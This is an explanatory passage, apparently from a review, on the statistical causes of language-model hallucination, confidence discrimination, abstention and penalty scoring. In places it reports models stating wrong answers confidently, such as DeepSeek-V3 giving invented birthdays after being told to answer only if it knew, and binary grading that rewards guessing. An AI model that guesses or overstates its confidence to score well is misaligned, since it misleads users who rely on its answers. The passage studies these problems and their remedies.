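- δ is a simple measure of miscalibration. Let *T* be the set of texts that the model labels valid. Then δ = |*q*(*T*) − *p*(*T*)|, where *q*(*T*) is the probability that the model generates a text from *T* and *p*(*T*) is the probability that a real text comes from *T*.

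An invented world of 100 people shows how the terms fit together. Every text names a person and one of 365 possible birthdays, so 100 possible texts are true and 36,400 are false. Writers mention everyone equally often and never make mistakes. The training data happen to cover 80 people. A well-trained base model gives each of the 80 true texts about them a probability of 1%. It spreads the remaining 20% evenly over the 7,300 possible texts about the other 20 people, which gives each one a probability of 1/36,500.

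That is just below the threshold of 1/36,400, so the model labels every sentence about the 20 unfamiliar people "invalid". It mislabels their 20 true sentences, which make up 10% of the Is-It-Valid examples. The familiar sentences have 80% of the probability in both the model and the real text, so δ is zero. The bound is 2 × 10% − 0.3% − 0 = 19.7%, and the model's actual error rate is 20% × 364/365 = 19.9%.

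The proof treats texts above and below the threshold separately. Each error above the threshold makes up 1/(2|*E*|) of the Is-It-Valid examples, and the model generates it with a probability of more than 1/|*E*|, which is more than twice that share. Below the threshold, the model's labelling mistakes are the valid texts. Their total probability in real text is twice their share of the Is-It-Valid examples, because valid texts make up half of those examples. The model's probability of generating a text below the threshold is within δ of that total. Valid texts account for at most |*V*|/|*E*| of the model's probability there, since there are at most |*V*| of them and each has a probability of at most 1/|*E*|. The rest of the model's probability below the threshold falls on errors.

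### Why pretraining makes the miscalibration small

Pretraining minimises cross-entropy loss, the average of −ln *q*(*x*) over real texts, where *q*(*x*) is the probability the model assigns to text *x*. The loss is high when the model assigns very low probability to many real texts.

Suppose we multiply the probability of every text in *T* by a factor *s* and then rescale all the probabilities so that they still add up to 1. The loss becomes

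*L*(*s*) = constant − *p*(*T*)·ln *s* + ln(*s*·*q*(*T*) + 1 − *q*(*T*)),

and its slope at *s* = 1 is *q*(*T*) − *p*(*T*). The size of that slope is δ. If δ is not zero, a small change in *s* lowers the loss, so training has not yet reached a minimum. Any network flexible enough to make this adjustment should therefore end up with a small δ.

In the invented world, three models that have learned the same 80 birthdays have very different losses:

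| Probability the model puts on the 80 familiar sentences | Error rate | δ | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80%, as in real text | 19.9% | 0 | 5.79 |
| 99% | 1.0% | 19% | 6.21 |
| 100% | 0% | 20% | Infinite |

The first model makes about 20 times as many errors as the second, but pretraining favours it because its loss is lower. The third model makes no errors, but it gives zero probability to true sentences that occur in real text, so its loss is infinite.

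This derivation uses the loss on all real text, but developers can only compute the loss on the text they have. A model that only repeated its training data would do well on that text and make no errors if the data were true. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge this, but answer that such a model would fail to predict new text, which is the purpose of pretraining. As evidence that real base models are calibrated, they cite OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions. The base model's probabilities closely matched how often it was right, and reinforcement learning, a form of post-training, made the match worse. This result supports the theory, though calibration on multiple-choice answers is not quite the same quantity as δ.

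Adding examples of "I don't know" to the training text would not solve the problem. People write "I don't know" when they lack a fact, and obituary writers usually know the person's date of birth. A model that imitates such texts will say "I don't know" as often as their writers do, which may be much less often than the model lacks the fact.

### The birthday calculation

For arbitrary facts, Kalai and colleagues turn the general bound into one that uses the singleton rate, sr. Each question in their model has one correct answer, which nature picks at random from a fixed set. Each training example contains either that answer or "I don't know". A question counts as a singleton if the training data answer it exactly once. With *N* training examples and at least 99% probability,

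err ≥ sr − 2/min|*E*꜀| − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − δ.

Here |*E*꜀| is the number of wrong answers to question *c*, and min|*E*꜀| is the smallest value across all questions. The numerator is 2 because each question has two valid replies, the right answer and "I don't know". The third term allows for chance variation in which examples the training data include.

The singleton rate can stand in for errᵢᵢᵥ because the model's output can't depend on answers it has never seen. We can therefore treat those answers as if they were chosen at random after training. The model's labels on unseen facts are no better than coin tosses, so their expected error is one half. The factor of 2 in the general bound cancels that half, leaving the whole missing mass, which is the total probability of the unseen facts.

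For birthdays with a singleton rate of 20%, 364 wrong dates per person and δ = 0, the second term is 2/364, or 0.5%. The rest depends on the amount of data:

| Training examples | Third term | Minimum error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | (35 + 69.1)/316.2 = 32.9% | None, since the result is below zero |
| 1,000,000 | (35 + 82.9)/1,000 = 11.8% | 20% − 0.5% − 11.8% = 7.7% |
| 100,000,000 | (35 + 110.5)/10,000 = 1.5% | 20% − 0.5% − 1.5% = 18.0% |

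The minimum rises with *N* because chance has less effect on a larger sample, not because more data make a model worse. More data can help by lowering the singleton rate. The 20% figure is an illustration. Companies rarely publish their training data, so outsiders can't compute the rate for a commercial model.

The same theorem also gives an upper limit on the lowest error rate a calibrated model can achieve in this setting. A simple method that memorises every answer in the data and guesses evenly about the rest is perfectly calibrated, and with a hundred million examples its error rate is at most 20.1%. The minimum therefore lies between 18.0% and 20.1%, so no calibrated method can do much better than this one.

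### Errors with other causes

The theory predicts that base models will rarely misspell words or get national capitals wrong, since spelling follows learnable patterns and capitals appear many times in the training text. It also allows for errors that come from a poor model rather than from missing facts. For example, a trigram model predicts each word from only the two words before it. After "She lost it and was completely out of", its prediction depends only on "out of", so it can't use "She" to choose between "her mind" and "his mind". If sentences about "she" and "he" are equally common, it will be wrong at least half the time, regardless of how much text it was trained on.

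Kalai and colleagues found a similar weakness when they asked models how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK. DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. DeepSeek-R1, a related model that writes out its reasoning before answering, spelled out the word and correctly counted one. Better reasoning fixes this kind of error, but it can't recover a birthday that wasn't in the training data.

The singleton argument doesn't explain invented references well. In the first version of their abstract, Kalai and Vempala note that references to books and articles tend to appear more than once in training data, so there is no statistical reason for pretraining to produce false ones. They suggest that different architectures or learning algorithms might reduce them. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the *Nature* version of the 2025 paper, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026)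 propose that a neural network is a less reliable store of titles than a database. If so, some of the best-known hallucinations are failures of storage, and the theorem doesn't imply that they must persist. The invented court cases in the New York brief may also be failures of this kind, since later rulings and articles often cite published cases.

### Experiments with singletons and deliberate miscalibration

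Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, used small, controlled models to test how hallucination varies with the share of facts that appear only once in training. They built training sets of 10,000 statements from the film database IMDb, each listing an actor, a co-star, a film, a director, a genre and a year, and varied how often facts repeated. They then trained bigram models, which choose each item based only on the one before it, and had each model generate 10,000 new statements. As the share of facts appearing only once rose from 0% to 100%, the hallucination rate rose roughly linearly from about 0% to about 50%.

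That is only half the singleton rate, but it doesn't contradict the theorem, because the theorem subtracts miscalibration from that rate, and the models became less calibrated as singletons became more common. The result supports the direction of the effect, but it also shows that the singleton rate alone poorly predicts how often a particular model will hallucinate. Miao and Kearns found that the relationship varied considerably with the type of model and the data.

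They next made models miscalibrated on purpose. In bigram models trained on 5,000 statements, they gave extra weight to 312 of the statements, about 6%. This halved hallucination in some cases, although the singleton rate had not changed. The effect disappeared when they gave extra weight to all the statements, because their proportions were then the same as at the start.

To see whether this worked in neural networks, they wrote 10,000 artificial biographies with seven attributes each and fine-tuned four models from 2019 and 2020 on them. In the T5-Small run, where the singleton rate was about 28%, they trained normally for the first two-thirds and then repeated 5% of the examples ten times each. Hallucination in freely generated biographies fell by roughly 40%. Accuracy on direct prompts, such as the start of a sentence about a person's birthday, stayed about the same after the change,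 whereas ordinary training would have continued to improve it slowly.

In the two GPT-2 models, whose design is closer to that of today's chatbots, late repetition increased hallucinations and early repetition reduced them by only 8–10%. The 40% figure is therefore a poor guide to how well the method would work in a modern chatbot. Miao and Kearns think repetition shifts probability towards facts the model has learned well, which makes it less likely to produce uncertain ones. They warn that a model may then mention the repeated facts too often, a loss of breadth like the one in the language-generation proofs. Repetition also conflicts with the common practice of removing duplicates from training data, which developers do partly to help models generalise.

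### Whether saying new things is itself the cause

Miscalibration can reduce hallucination, but Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, show that within Kalai and Vempala's framework, even giving up calibration entirely is not enough to avoid it. They define a model's innovation rate as the probability that it generates a statement absent from its training data. If the training data are all true, every hallucination is an innovation. Das and Srivastava prove that, under two assumptions, nearly every innovation is also a hallucination.

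The first assumption is that true statements are rare: there are at most *K* of them, far fewer than the number of statements absent from the training data, |*U*|. The second is that, given the training data, all absent statements are equally likely to be true. Any new statement is then true with a probability of at most *K*/|*U*|. For a chosen failure probability η, they show that with probability at least 1 − η,

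hallucination rate ≥ innovation rate × (1 − *K*/(η|*U*|)).

If *K*/|*U*| is one in a million and η is 1%, at least 99.99% of the model's new statements are false. The formula doesn't include calibration, so a miscalibrated model avoids hallucination only by producing fewer new statements. This is consistent with what Miao and Kearns found.

The size of the training set doesn't appear in the bound either. Under the same two assumptions, Kalai and Vempala's bound has an error term that grows with the number of training examples. With the numbers above, their bound no longer implies any hallucination once there are about 10,000 examples. That left open the possibility that a large enough training set would remove hallucination. Das and Srivastava show that more data helps only if it reduces the model's tendency to say things that aren't in the data.

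Of all the mathematical results, this one comes closest to the premise that a single mechanism produces both the ability and the fault. But it depends mainly on the second assumption, which rules out learning any pattern that extends to new cases. Under that assumption, a model that had read a million correct sums would have no basis for rating an unseen correct sum as more likely to be true than an unseen wrong one. Das and Srivastava also prove a version in which some absent statements may be up to *r* times as likely to be true as the average. With the numbers above, the bound in that version disappears once *r* reaches 10,000, and *r* can easily be higher than that for facts that follow a rule, such as sums. The theorem therefore describes new claims about birthdays much better than new claims in general.

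Das and Srivastava's experiments don't settle how far the result extends. When they repeated Miao and Kearns's design with artificial biographies, the innovation and hallucination rates were identical, which they say might have been expected for data with so little structure. They then trained simple word-sequence models on 2,350 short customer reviews and judged by hand whether each of about 900 outputs could be a review. Four language models also judged the outputs. The share of outputs that failed this test closely tracked the share that were new. However, the test measures whether a text reads like a review, not whether it is true. Simple word-sequence models also often produce garbled text when they depart from their data, while modern chatbots write new sentences that are usually coherent. Das and Srivastava say it is unclear whether the relationship holds for modern models, and that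 feedback on outputs may reduce hallucination while innovation continues.

### What changes after pretraining

The theorems guarantee errors only when δ is small. Pretraining keeps δ small by minimising cross-entropy loss, but post-training uses other objectives. Suppose developers train the model of the invented world to reply "I don't know" about the 20 unfamiliar people. The model then puts 20% of its probability on a reply that never appears in the original text, so δ is 20%. The bound falls to about zero, and the model makes no errors.

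This is why Kalai and colleagues write that aligned models "should be poorly calibrated", by which they mean that such models should not reproduce the statistics of their training text. The model in the example is still right whenever it gives a date, so its stated confidence can be perfectly calibrated. The argument thus supports the training claim for base models, with pretraining on text as the cause, but not the strict claim.

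It also gives little support to the claim that avoiding errors means losing correct answers where a model has no information at all. If someone asks about each of the 100 people once, and the model guesses about the 20 it has never read about, it will get an average of 20/365, or about 0.05, answers right. Declining all 20 removes nearly 20 errors and loses almost no correct answers. Avoiding the errors that the theorem guarantees therefore loses the fewest correct answers, provided that the model can tell unfamiliar people from familiar ones. Real models also have many half-learned facts, for which a guess has a fair chance of being right, so declining to answer loses more correct answers.

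An experiment in the *Nature* article shows both effects in four models that were among the leading ones in late 2025. The researchers had each model answer the 4,326 questions of SimpleQA twice, and then asked the same model whether its two answers were consistent. If they were not, the system declined to answer. The published scores imply these results per 100 questions:

| Model | Correct before | Correct after | Wrong before | Wrong after |
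|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 | 61 | 28 | 9 |
| GPT-5 | 49 | 42 | 44 | 14 |
| Grok 4 | 49 | 36 | 47 | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 | 34 | 30 | 20 |

For three of the four models, this simple check removed about two-thirds of the errors without any further training, so pretraining can't have made those errors unavoidable. Every model also lost some correct answers, between 3 and 13 per 100 questions. The check is crude, and a better method might lose fewer.

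Current post-training methods have not stopped models from guessing. In May 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong. Kalai and colleagues attribute this guessing to the way tests are scored, an explanation separate from the theorems about pretraining.

Search tools also help by supplying facts that the model never learned. Das and Srivastava suggest treating the model and its search tool as one system whose data include everything it can retrieve. Retrieval shrinks the set of unseen facts, but the system can still produce statements that go beyond what it found. Searching also does little to prevent mistakes such as miscounting letters. Kalai and colleagues point out in OpenAI's announcement that some questions are unanswerable regardless of the model's size or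 the quality of its search. If nobody has published a person's birthday, even a system with a search engine can only guess or report that the date is unavailable.

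## How well models can tell their right answers from their wrong ones

The number of correct answers a model loses by abstaining depends on its discrimination, meaning how well its confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones. A model can be well calibrated and still discriminate poorly. Yona and colleagues give the example of a perfectly calibrated model that is right 60% of the time and gives every answer a confidence of 60%. Depending on whether the confidence threshold is below or above 60%, this model either answers every question, getting 40 in 100 wrong, or abstains on all of them and loses the 60 it would have got right.

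### Measuring discrimination

Researchers usually measure discrimination with AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) defines it as the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with half credit for ties. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance level, and 1.0 is perfect separation.

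Suppose a model gives three right answers with confidences of 90%, 80% and 60%, and two wrong ones with 70% and 50%. The right answer has the higher confidence in five of the six possible pairs of a right and a wrong answer, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. Halving all the confidences would change the calibration but not the AUROC, which depends only on their order. The model that always gives 60% confidence has an AUROC of 0.5.

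The confidence score can be the probability a model assigns to its answer, a percentage it generates as text, the agreement between repeated answers to the same question, or the output of a classifier applied to the model's internal activity. An AUROC therefore depends on both the model and the method used to measure its confidence, and a low value may only mean that the method is poor.

### Early evidence of a usable signal

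Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, studied four Anthropic models with between 800 million and 52 billion parameters. The largest models were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions with lettered options, though replacing an option with "none of the above" reduced both calibration and accuracy. The researchers also had the models judge their own answers as "True" or "False", and used the probability a model gave to "True" as its confidence. On tasks with short answers, this worked better if the model first saw several other answers it had given to the same question.

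They also trained models to predict, before answering, whether they would be right. For each trivia question they sampled 30 answers, then trained an extra output of the network to predict the share that were correct. The largest model's predictor reached an AUROC of 0.864 on new trivia questions. Trained only on trivia, it scored 0.928 on arithmetic but was much less reliable on writing Python functions (0.687) and mathematical word problems (0.624). Adding arithmetic, Python and a word-prediction task to the training raised the score on word problems to 0.752, even though the training still included no word problems.

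OpenAI's 2023 measurements of GPT-4, mentioned earlier, covered only calibration. On part of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on 57 subjects, post-training widened the average gap between the model's probabilities and how often it was right from 0.7 to 7.4 percentage points. But reinforcement learning can worsen calibration without erasing the information about which answers are likely to be right. Kadavath and his co-authors found similar miscalibration in their own models after reinforcement learning, and largely corrected it by changing the temperature, a single number that makes all of a model's probabilities more or less extreme. That adjustment adds no information about any particular question, so the information must still have been in the models' probabilities.

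Later work suggests that the damage depends on the training method. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) found that base models of all sizes were well calibrated about the meaning of their answers, even when they answered in full sentences. In a comparison of three versions of Mistral-7B, the version trained on example answers stayed fairly well calibrated, but further training on preferences between pairs of answers made calibration significantly worse. The usual training of assistants can therefore cause overconfidence, but this does not show that it makes the model unable to separate right answers from wrong ones.

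### Disagreement between repeated answers

A model that is guessing often gives a different answer each time. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, turned this into a measure. Their method samples ten answers to a question and groups those that mean the same thing, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one answer. It then calculates

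semantic entropy = −Σ *p* ln *p*,

where *p* is the share of answers in each group. Ten answers with the same meaning give 0, an even split between two meanings gives 0.69, and ten different meanings give 2.30. A high value is a warning that the answer may be wrong.

Across 30 combinations of models and tasks, semantic entropy averaged an AUROC of 0.790. Entropy calculated without grouping answers by meaning scored 0.691, and the True-or-False method scored 0.698. The models had 7 to 70 billion parameters and are now several generations old.

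Semantic entropy's advantage over simpler methods now looks less secure. *Does the Ranking Hold?* (2026) tested two models of about 3 billion parameters on 200 trivia questions each. Semantic entropy scored 0.691 on one and 0.892 on the other. A method that only counts the words repeated answers share, and takes much less computation, scored 0.836 and 0.873. The differences between the two methods on each model were too small to be statistically reliable. Checking repeated answers for disagreement still works, but grouping them by meaning may add little when they are short.

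Farquhar and his co-authors acknowledge that their method can't catch an error that a model repeats every time, such as a common misconception in its training data. *The Detectability Gap* (2026) sorted errors by whether they changed between attempts. Disagreement between attempts detected the changing errors with an AUROC of 0.80–0.96, but the repeated ones with an AUROC of only 0.34–0.55. The gap is partly due to how the paper sorted the errors, because it used a statistic closely related to disagreement. The result still shows why asking again doesn't protect against an error the model repeats.

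Reasoning before answering may make a model's right and wrong answers slightly harder to tell apart. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) compared models with reasoning turned on and off. In one comparison of 8-billion-parameter models, using agreement between answers to separate right from wrong gave an AUROC of 0.952 without reasoning and 0.918 with it. AUROC was also lower with reasoning in the other three comparisons.

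### How a network recognises a name

Language models have a rough equivalent of the lookup table's check for whether it contains an entry. *Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) found it in Google's Gemma 2 models and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B using sparse autoencoders, separate networks that break a model's internal activity into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Some features were active almost only on names the model had facts about, and others almost only on names it didn't. The same features made this distinction for basketball players, films, songs and cities.

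These features affect what the model does. Ferrando and his co-authors asked the smallest model, Gemma 2 2B, 100 questions about unfamiliar names. When they strengthened an "unknown" feature, the model declined nearly all of them, and the same change could make it decline a question about a famous player. Strengthening a "known" feature made it invent facts about a player who doesn't exist. Effects in the larger models were weaker. Part of the mechanism involves the attention heads, which carry information from one word to another. The "unknown" feature reduced later heads' attention to the name, which made it harder for the model to retrieve facts about it.

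The researchers found the features in the base model, and the same features also controlled refusals in the chat model. Apparently, pretraining had produced a way to recognise familiar names, and post-training then connected it to the decision to answer. This counts against the idea that learning to predict text gives a model nothing it could use to avoid making up an answer.

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced a related mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Features that lead the model to say it can't answer are active by default in conversations. Michael Jordan is a familiar name, so a question about his sport activates "known answer" features, which suppress the default ones and let the model answer "Basketball". The invented name Michael Batkin doesn't activate the "known answer" features, so the model declines to answer. When the researchers activated them artificially, the model named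 a seemingly random sport for Batkin.

They also found a case where the mechanism failed without their intervention. Asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous image recognition paper from his field that he did not write. His name was familiar enough to activate some of the "known" features, which weakened the refusal enough for the model to answer, although it couldn't correctly name one of his papers. When the researchers suppressed the "known" features strongly enough, the model declined.

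The gate thus depends on whether the name is familiar, which is only a rough guide to whether the model has learned the particular fact. Ferrando and his co-authors counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right and as unknown if it got them all wrong. They left out the cases in between, which made the distinction look cleaner than it usually is. When they looked for a feature that predicted wrong answers directly, the best one in a small Gemma model had an AUROC of 0.73. The Anthropic account is also incomplete. The researchers had to change the features by far more than their natural variation, and activating the "unknown name" features alone did not make the model decline the question about Jordan.

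### What imperfect discrimination costs

The simulation described earlier estimates what would be lost if models can't fully separate their true answers from their false ones, as Yona and colleagues conjecture. It used 25,000 imaginary answers, 75% of them right. The researchers drew a confidence score between 0 and 1 for each answer, with right answers tending to score higher than wrong ones, and then calibrated the scores. The AUROC was 0.71.

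If the model answers only when its original score is above *t*, the distributions they chose imply that

share of right answers kept = 1 − *t*¹·⁸

share of wrong answers kept = (1 − *t*)¹·³.

For 100 questions, these formulas give the following results:

| Threshold *t* | Right answers given | Wrong answers given | Share of right answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75 | 25 | 0% |
| 0.16 | 72 | 20 | 4% |
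| 0.32 | 65 | 15 | 13% |
| 0.51 | 53 | 10 | 29% |
| 0.71 | 35 | 5 | 54% |
| 0.92 | 11 | 1 | 85% |

The formulas give a loss of 54% at five errors, while the random sample in the simulation gave 52%. Removing the first five errors loses about 3 right answers, but going from ten errors to five loses about 18. The lowest scores belong mainly to wrong answers, so a low threshold removes errors while withholding few right answers. Higher thresholds withhold more and more right answers for each error they remove. With five errors left, the model answers only 40 questions, so about one in eight of its answers is still wrong.

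According to Yona and colleagues, cutting errors from 25% to 5% would mean losing about 28% of right answers at an AUROC of 0.85. The loss would fall below 5% only at an AUROC of about 0.95 or higher. These figures don't depend much on exactly how the scores are distributed. If the scores of right and wrong answers follow two bell curves of equal width, the loss is 52% at an AUROC of 0.71, 27% at 0.85 and 7% at 0.95.

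The number of right answers a model must withhold to remove its errors can depend heavily on the kinds of errors it makes. Suppose a model gives 25 wrong answers, and 20 of them have lower confidence scores than all its right answers, while the other five have higher scores than all of them. Its AUROC is 0.80. It can remove the first 20 errors without losing any right answers, but to remove any of the last five, it would have to withhold every right answer first. A model that is unsure about most of its errors and certain about a few would behave roughly like this. Yona and colleagues recognise that AUROC can hide such differences, which is one reason they ask researchers to publish the whole curve.

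### Testing the conjecture on newer models

The conjecture rests on observation, and no theorem sets an upper limit on AUROC for real questions. Yona and colleagues report that published values for factual questions cluster between 0.70 and 0.85. Their main examples are 0.790 for semantic entropy, 0.79 for GPT-4 on medical questions and 0.68–0.72 for GPT-4o-mini on biographies, all from models released by 2024. They also note that classifiers trained to detect truth from a model's internal activity often fail on new kinds of questions. They doubt that, for the many rare facts, the information is there for better classifiers to find.

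In *The Metacognitive Profile Atlas*, Cacioli (2026) asked 33 models 1,500 MMLU questions in March and April 2026 and had them rate their confidence from 0 to 100. AUROC, which measures how well confidence separated right answers from wrong ones, ranged from 0.498 for a very small Gemma model to 0.806 for Claude Opus 4.6, while GPT-5.4 scored 0.649. A model's overall score could also hide large differences between subjects. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.889 on applied and professional questions but 0.485, no better than chance, on natural science.

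Cacioli also examined why some models improved. AUROC rose from 0.708 for Claude Opus 4.1 to 0.798 for Opus 4.5. Opus 4.1 had answered 80 questions wrongly with a confidence of at least 70. Opus 4.5 corrected 35% of these errors, and average confidence in the rest fell from 89 to 81. Opus 4.5 was therefore better at recognising doubtful answers. Yona and colleagues think this kind of improvement has contributed less to recent progress than learning more facts. The next two versions became more accurate, but their AUROC did not improve further. Google's Gemma models fit Yona and colleagues' view better. AUROC rose from 0.565 for Gemma 3 27B to 0.771 for Gemma 4 31B, mainly because the newer model corrected 83% of the older one's confident errors. Its average confidence in the new errors it made was still about 91%.

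Lucky guesses on multiple-choice questions limit how well a confidence score can separate right answers from wrong ones. Suppose a model knows the answers to 60 of 100 questions and guesses among four options on the rest. It gets 70 right, 10 of them by luck, and no confidence score can reliably rank the lucky guesses above the unlucky ones. Its expected AUROC is therefore at most about 0.93. For Opus 4.6, which was right 95% of the time, the same calculation gives a limit of about 0.99, so luck does not explain its result.

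Other recent results are higher. *Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions* (2026) reports AUROCs of 0.901 for JEV 1.13 and 0.895 for GPT-6 Luna Decisions, using the probability each model gave to its chosen option. The other four models scored between 0.784 and 0.865. GPT-6 Luna Decisions gave a probability of at least 90% on 979 of 1,271 questions and was wrong on 26 of them. Answering only those 979 would reduce its errors to about 2 per 100 questions asked, while withholding at most 23% of its correct answers.

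Training a classifier to predict whether an answer is right can also help. In *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models* (2026), an extra output trained this way reached 0.88, against 0.80 for three simpler statistical models. *MultiHaluDet* (2026) reports about 0.98 for a classifier that uses the internal activity of two 7-billion-parameter models. That classifier was trained and tested on parts of the same dataset, HaluEval, in which ChatGPT wrote many of the false answers on request. Detecting those answers is a different task from detecting a model's own mistakes on unfamiliar questions, so the result is only weak evidence against the conjecture.

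Multiple-choice exams also don't test whether a model can recall a fact without seeing options. The SimpleQA experiment from the *Nature* article described earlier tests this, and its results mostly look better than the simulation's. By withholding answers that differed between two attempts, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 each removed about 68% of their errors and lost about 14% of their right answers. On the simulated curve, removing the same share of errors would mean losing about 38% of right answers. Grok 4 lost about 27% of its right answers. Claude Opus 4.5 did no better than the simulation, losing 8% of its right answers to remove a third of its errors, but it had declined to answer about a third of the questions before the check.

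Outside factual recall, leaving out low-confidence tasks can remove some failures while losing almost no successes. In *Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026), Gemini 3.5 Flash succeeded on 80.5% of the tasks in AppWorld, a test in which models carry out tasks in simulated apps. Leaving out the 10% of tasks with the lowest confidence raised the success rate on the rest to 89.2%. Per 100 tasks, that removes nearly 10 of about 20 failures and loses less than one success.

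Some errors are very hard to detect from inside a model. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) studied questions about scientists that models answered wrongly even though they could supply each relevant fact when asked for it separately. With Llama 3.1 8B, methods based on the model's uncertainty or internal activity had AUROCs between 0.53 and 0.66. A checker that could read the scientists' full profiles reached 0.987. The researchers note that the comparison isn't equal, but it shows how much an outside source can add.

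The newer results therefore support a weaker version of the conjecture. Models still tell their right answers from their wrong ones imperfectly, and no AUROC for a model's own factual errors clearly reaches 0.95. But the estimate that half the right answers would be lost is too high for the best recent systems. An AUROC of 0.90 would imply a loss of about 17% under the bell-curve assumption, and the SimpleQA results suggest that two-thirds of errors can be removed with a smaller loss than that. The results also don't show that the remaining loss is permanent. Comparing models by AUROC will become harder as they improve. In *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (2026), a pilot with 108 scored questions per model, GPT-5 reached 0.919, but GPT-5.5 made no errors, so its AUROC could not be calculated.

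### Expressing doubt instead of declining

A model can label its guesses instead of withholding them. Yona and colleagues want each warning to match the model's internal uncertainty, which they measure by asking the same question repeatedly. If 4 of 10 repeated answers contradict the model's answer, its internal confidence is 0.6. They then ask how likely the answer would seem to a reader judging only by its wording. "He was born in 1961" might suggest 0.95, a gap of 0.35, while "I think it was 1961, but I'm not sure" might suggest 0.6, which leaves no gap. They call a response faithful if such gaps are small.

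Matching a model's wording to its internal confidence is easier than perfect discrimination, because the match doesn't depend on whether the answer is true. Leading models still do it badly, typically scoring between 0.5 and 0.7 on a scale where 0.5 means the wording has no relation to internal confidence and 1 means a perfect match. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) found that models' own wording separates right from wrong answers less well than their probabilities or the disagreement between their answers. Rewriting the answers to express a chosen confidence signal worked much better, with a correlation above 0.9 between the signal and the wording. Developers can also train models to express confidence accurately.

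Suppose the model in the simulation states answers above the 0.71 threshold plainly and hedges the rest. The reader gets 35 right and 5 wrong answers stated as fact, and 40 right and 20 wrong answers marked as uncertain. The model loses no right answers because it withholds nothing, but the reader has reason to doubt more than half of them and has to check all 60 hedged answers to find the 20 errors.

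The 20 marked errors no longer count as hallucinations. Part of this improvement comes from the definition, since the false statements are still there. But the warning also gives readers new information, and its value depends on how well the model's uncertainty separates right answers from wrong ones. Hedging makes mistakes in separating them less harmful, although it doesn't remove the problem. Someone who can check a date loses little when a model hedges a correct one, but a hedge may amount to a refusal for a reader who must act at once on a single answer.

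The five errors stated as fact are still hallucinations. A model that gave the same false answer every time with complete confidence would score perfectly on faithfulness. Yona and colleagues call such errors "honest mistakes" and say that only more knowledge can correct them. Recent models state many of their wrong answers with high confidence, though they might not give the same answers if asked again. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) tested models from six companies on questions that required gathering evidence, and found that they stated 72% of their wrong answers with a confidence of roughly 80 or more out of 100. GPT-5.6-sol rated its confidence between 90 and 100 for almost all its answers, while Claude Fable 5 varied its confidence more.

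One objection to hedging is that users prefer decisive answers. Yona and colleagues reply that a warning can apply to a single date or line of code, and that their proposal doesn't cover creative writing. They also expect uncertainty to matter more as models use search tools, because a model with low confidence in an answer can look it up instead of warning the user. But a model that searches only when its confidence is low won't check a false answer in which it has high confidence.

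## Scoring and training that reward admitting ignorance

A confidence signal prevents errors only if the model acts on it. Kalai and colleagues argue that models often fail to act on it because the tests developers use to compare them give no credit for "I don't know". Developers can change both test scoring and training rewards, so experiments can check this explanation.

### Why guessing pays on most tests

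Most tests of language models give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else. If a question asks for a stranger's birthday, guessing a random date has an expected score of 1/365, while declining to answer scores 0. Kalai and his co-authors prove in their Observation 1 that declining is never the best response under right-or-wrong scoring, whatever the test-taker believes about the answer. One of a finite number of possible responses earns the point, so at least one must have some chance of being right. That response has a higher expected score than declining, which always scores 0.

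A model that guesses when unsure will therefore outscore an equally knowledgeable model that admits its uncertainty. Search tools don't change this, because guessing still scores better when the search fails.

Kalai and colleagues also checked how ten influential benchmarks score a model that declines to answer. Nine of them, including the science test GPQA and the programming test SWE-bench, grade answers as right or wrong and give no credit for declining. The exception is WildBench, in which a language model rates replies to real users' requests on a scale from 1 to 10. Judging by the grader's instructions, "I don't know" may still score lower there than a fair reply that contains hallucinations.

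Observation 1 identifies an incentive but doesn't measure its effect on models. Benchmark scores affect models by influencing which data and methods developers choose. The effect is more direct in reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, where developers commonly use the same 1-or-0 scoring as the reward.

### A penalty that sets a confidence threshold

The remedy is to take points off for wrong answers. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer loses *L* points. A model that is right with probability *p* can expect

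*p* − (1 − *p*)*L*

points from answering. This is above zero only if *p* is greater than *L*/(1 + *L*). To make answering worthwhile only above a chosen confidence *t*, the examiner sets *L* = *t*/(1 − *t*). Here are the expected scores for three thresholds:

| Threshold *t* | Penalty *L* | Score if 60% confident | Score if 80% confident | Score if 95% confident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
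| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 | −1.0 | 0.5 |

The September 2025 version of the paper misprints the penalty for a threshold of 0.75 as 2, which is the penalty for a threshold of two-thirds. The *Nature* version gives the correct figure. It also describes another way to get the same effect, by giving *t* points for declining and not penalizing errors.

Some human exams, including earlier versions of the American SAT, have penalized wrong answers. Students know about the penalty in advance, and Kalai and colleagues want test questions for models to state it too. A model can then guess when there is no penalty and decline to answer when the penalty is large. If the question doesn't state the penalty, no single level of caution will suit all users.

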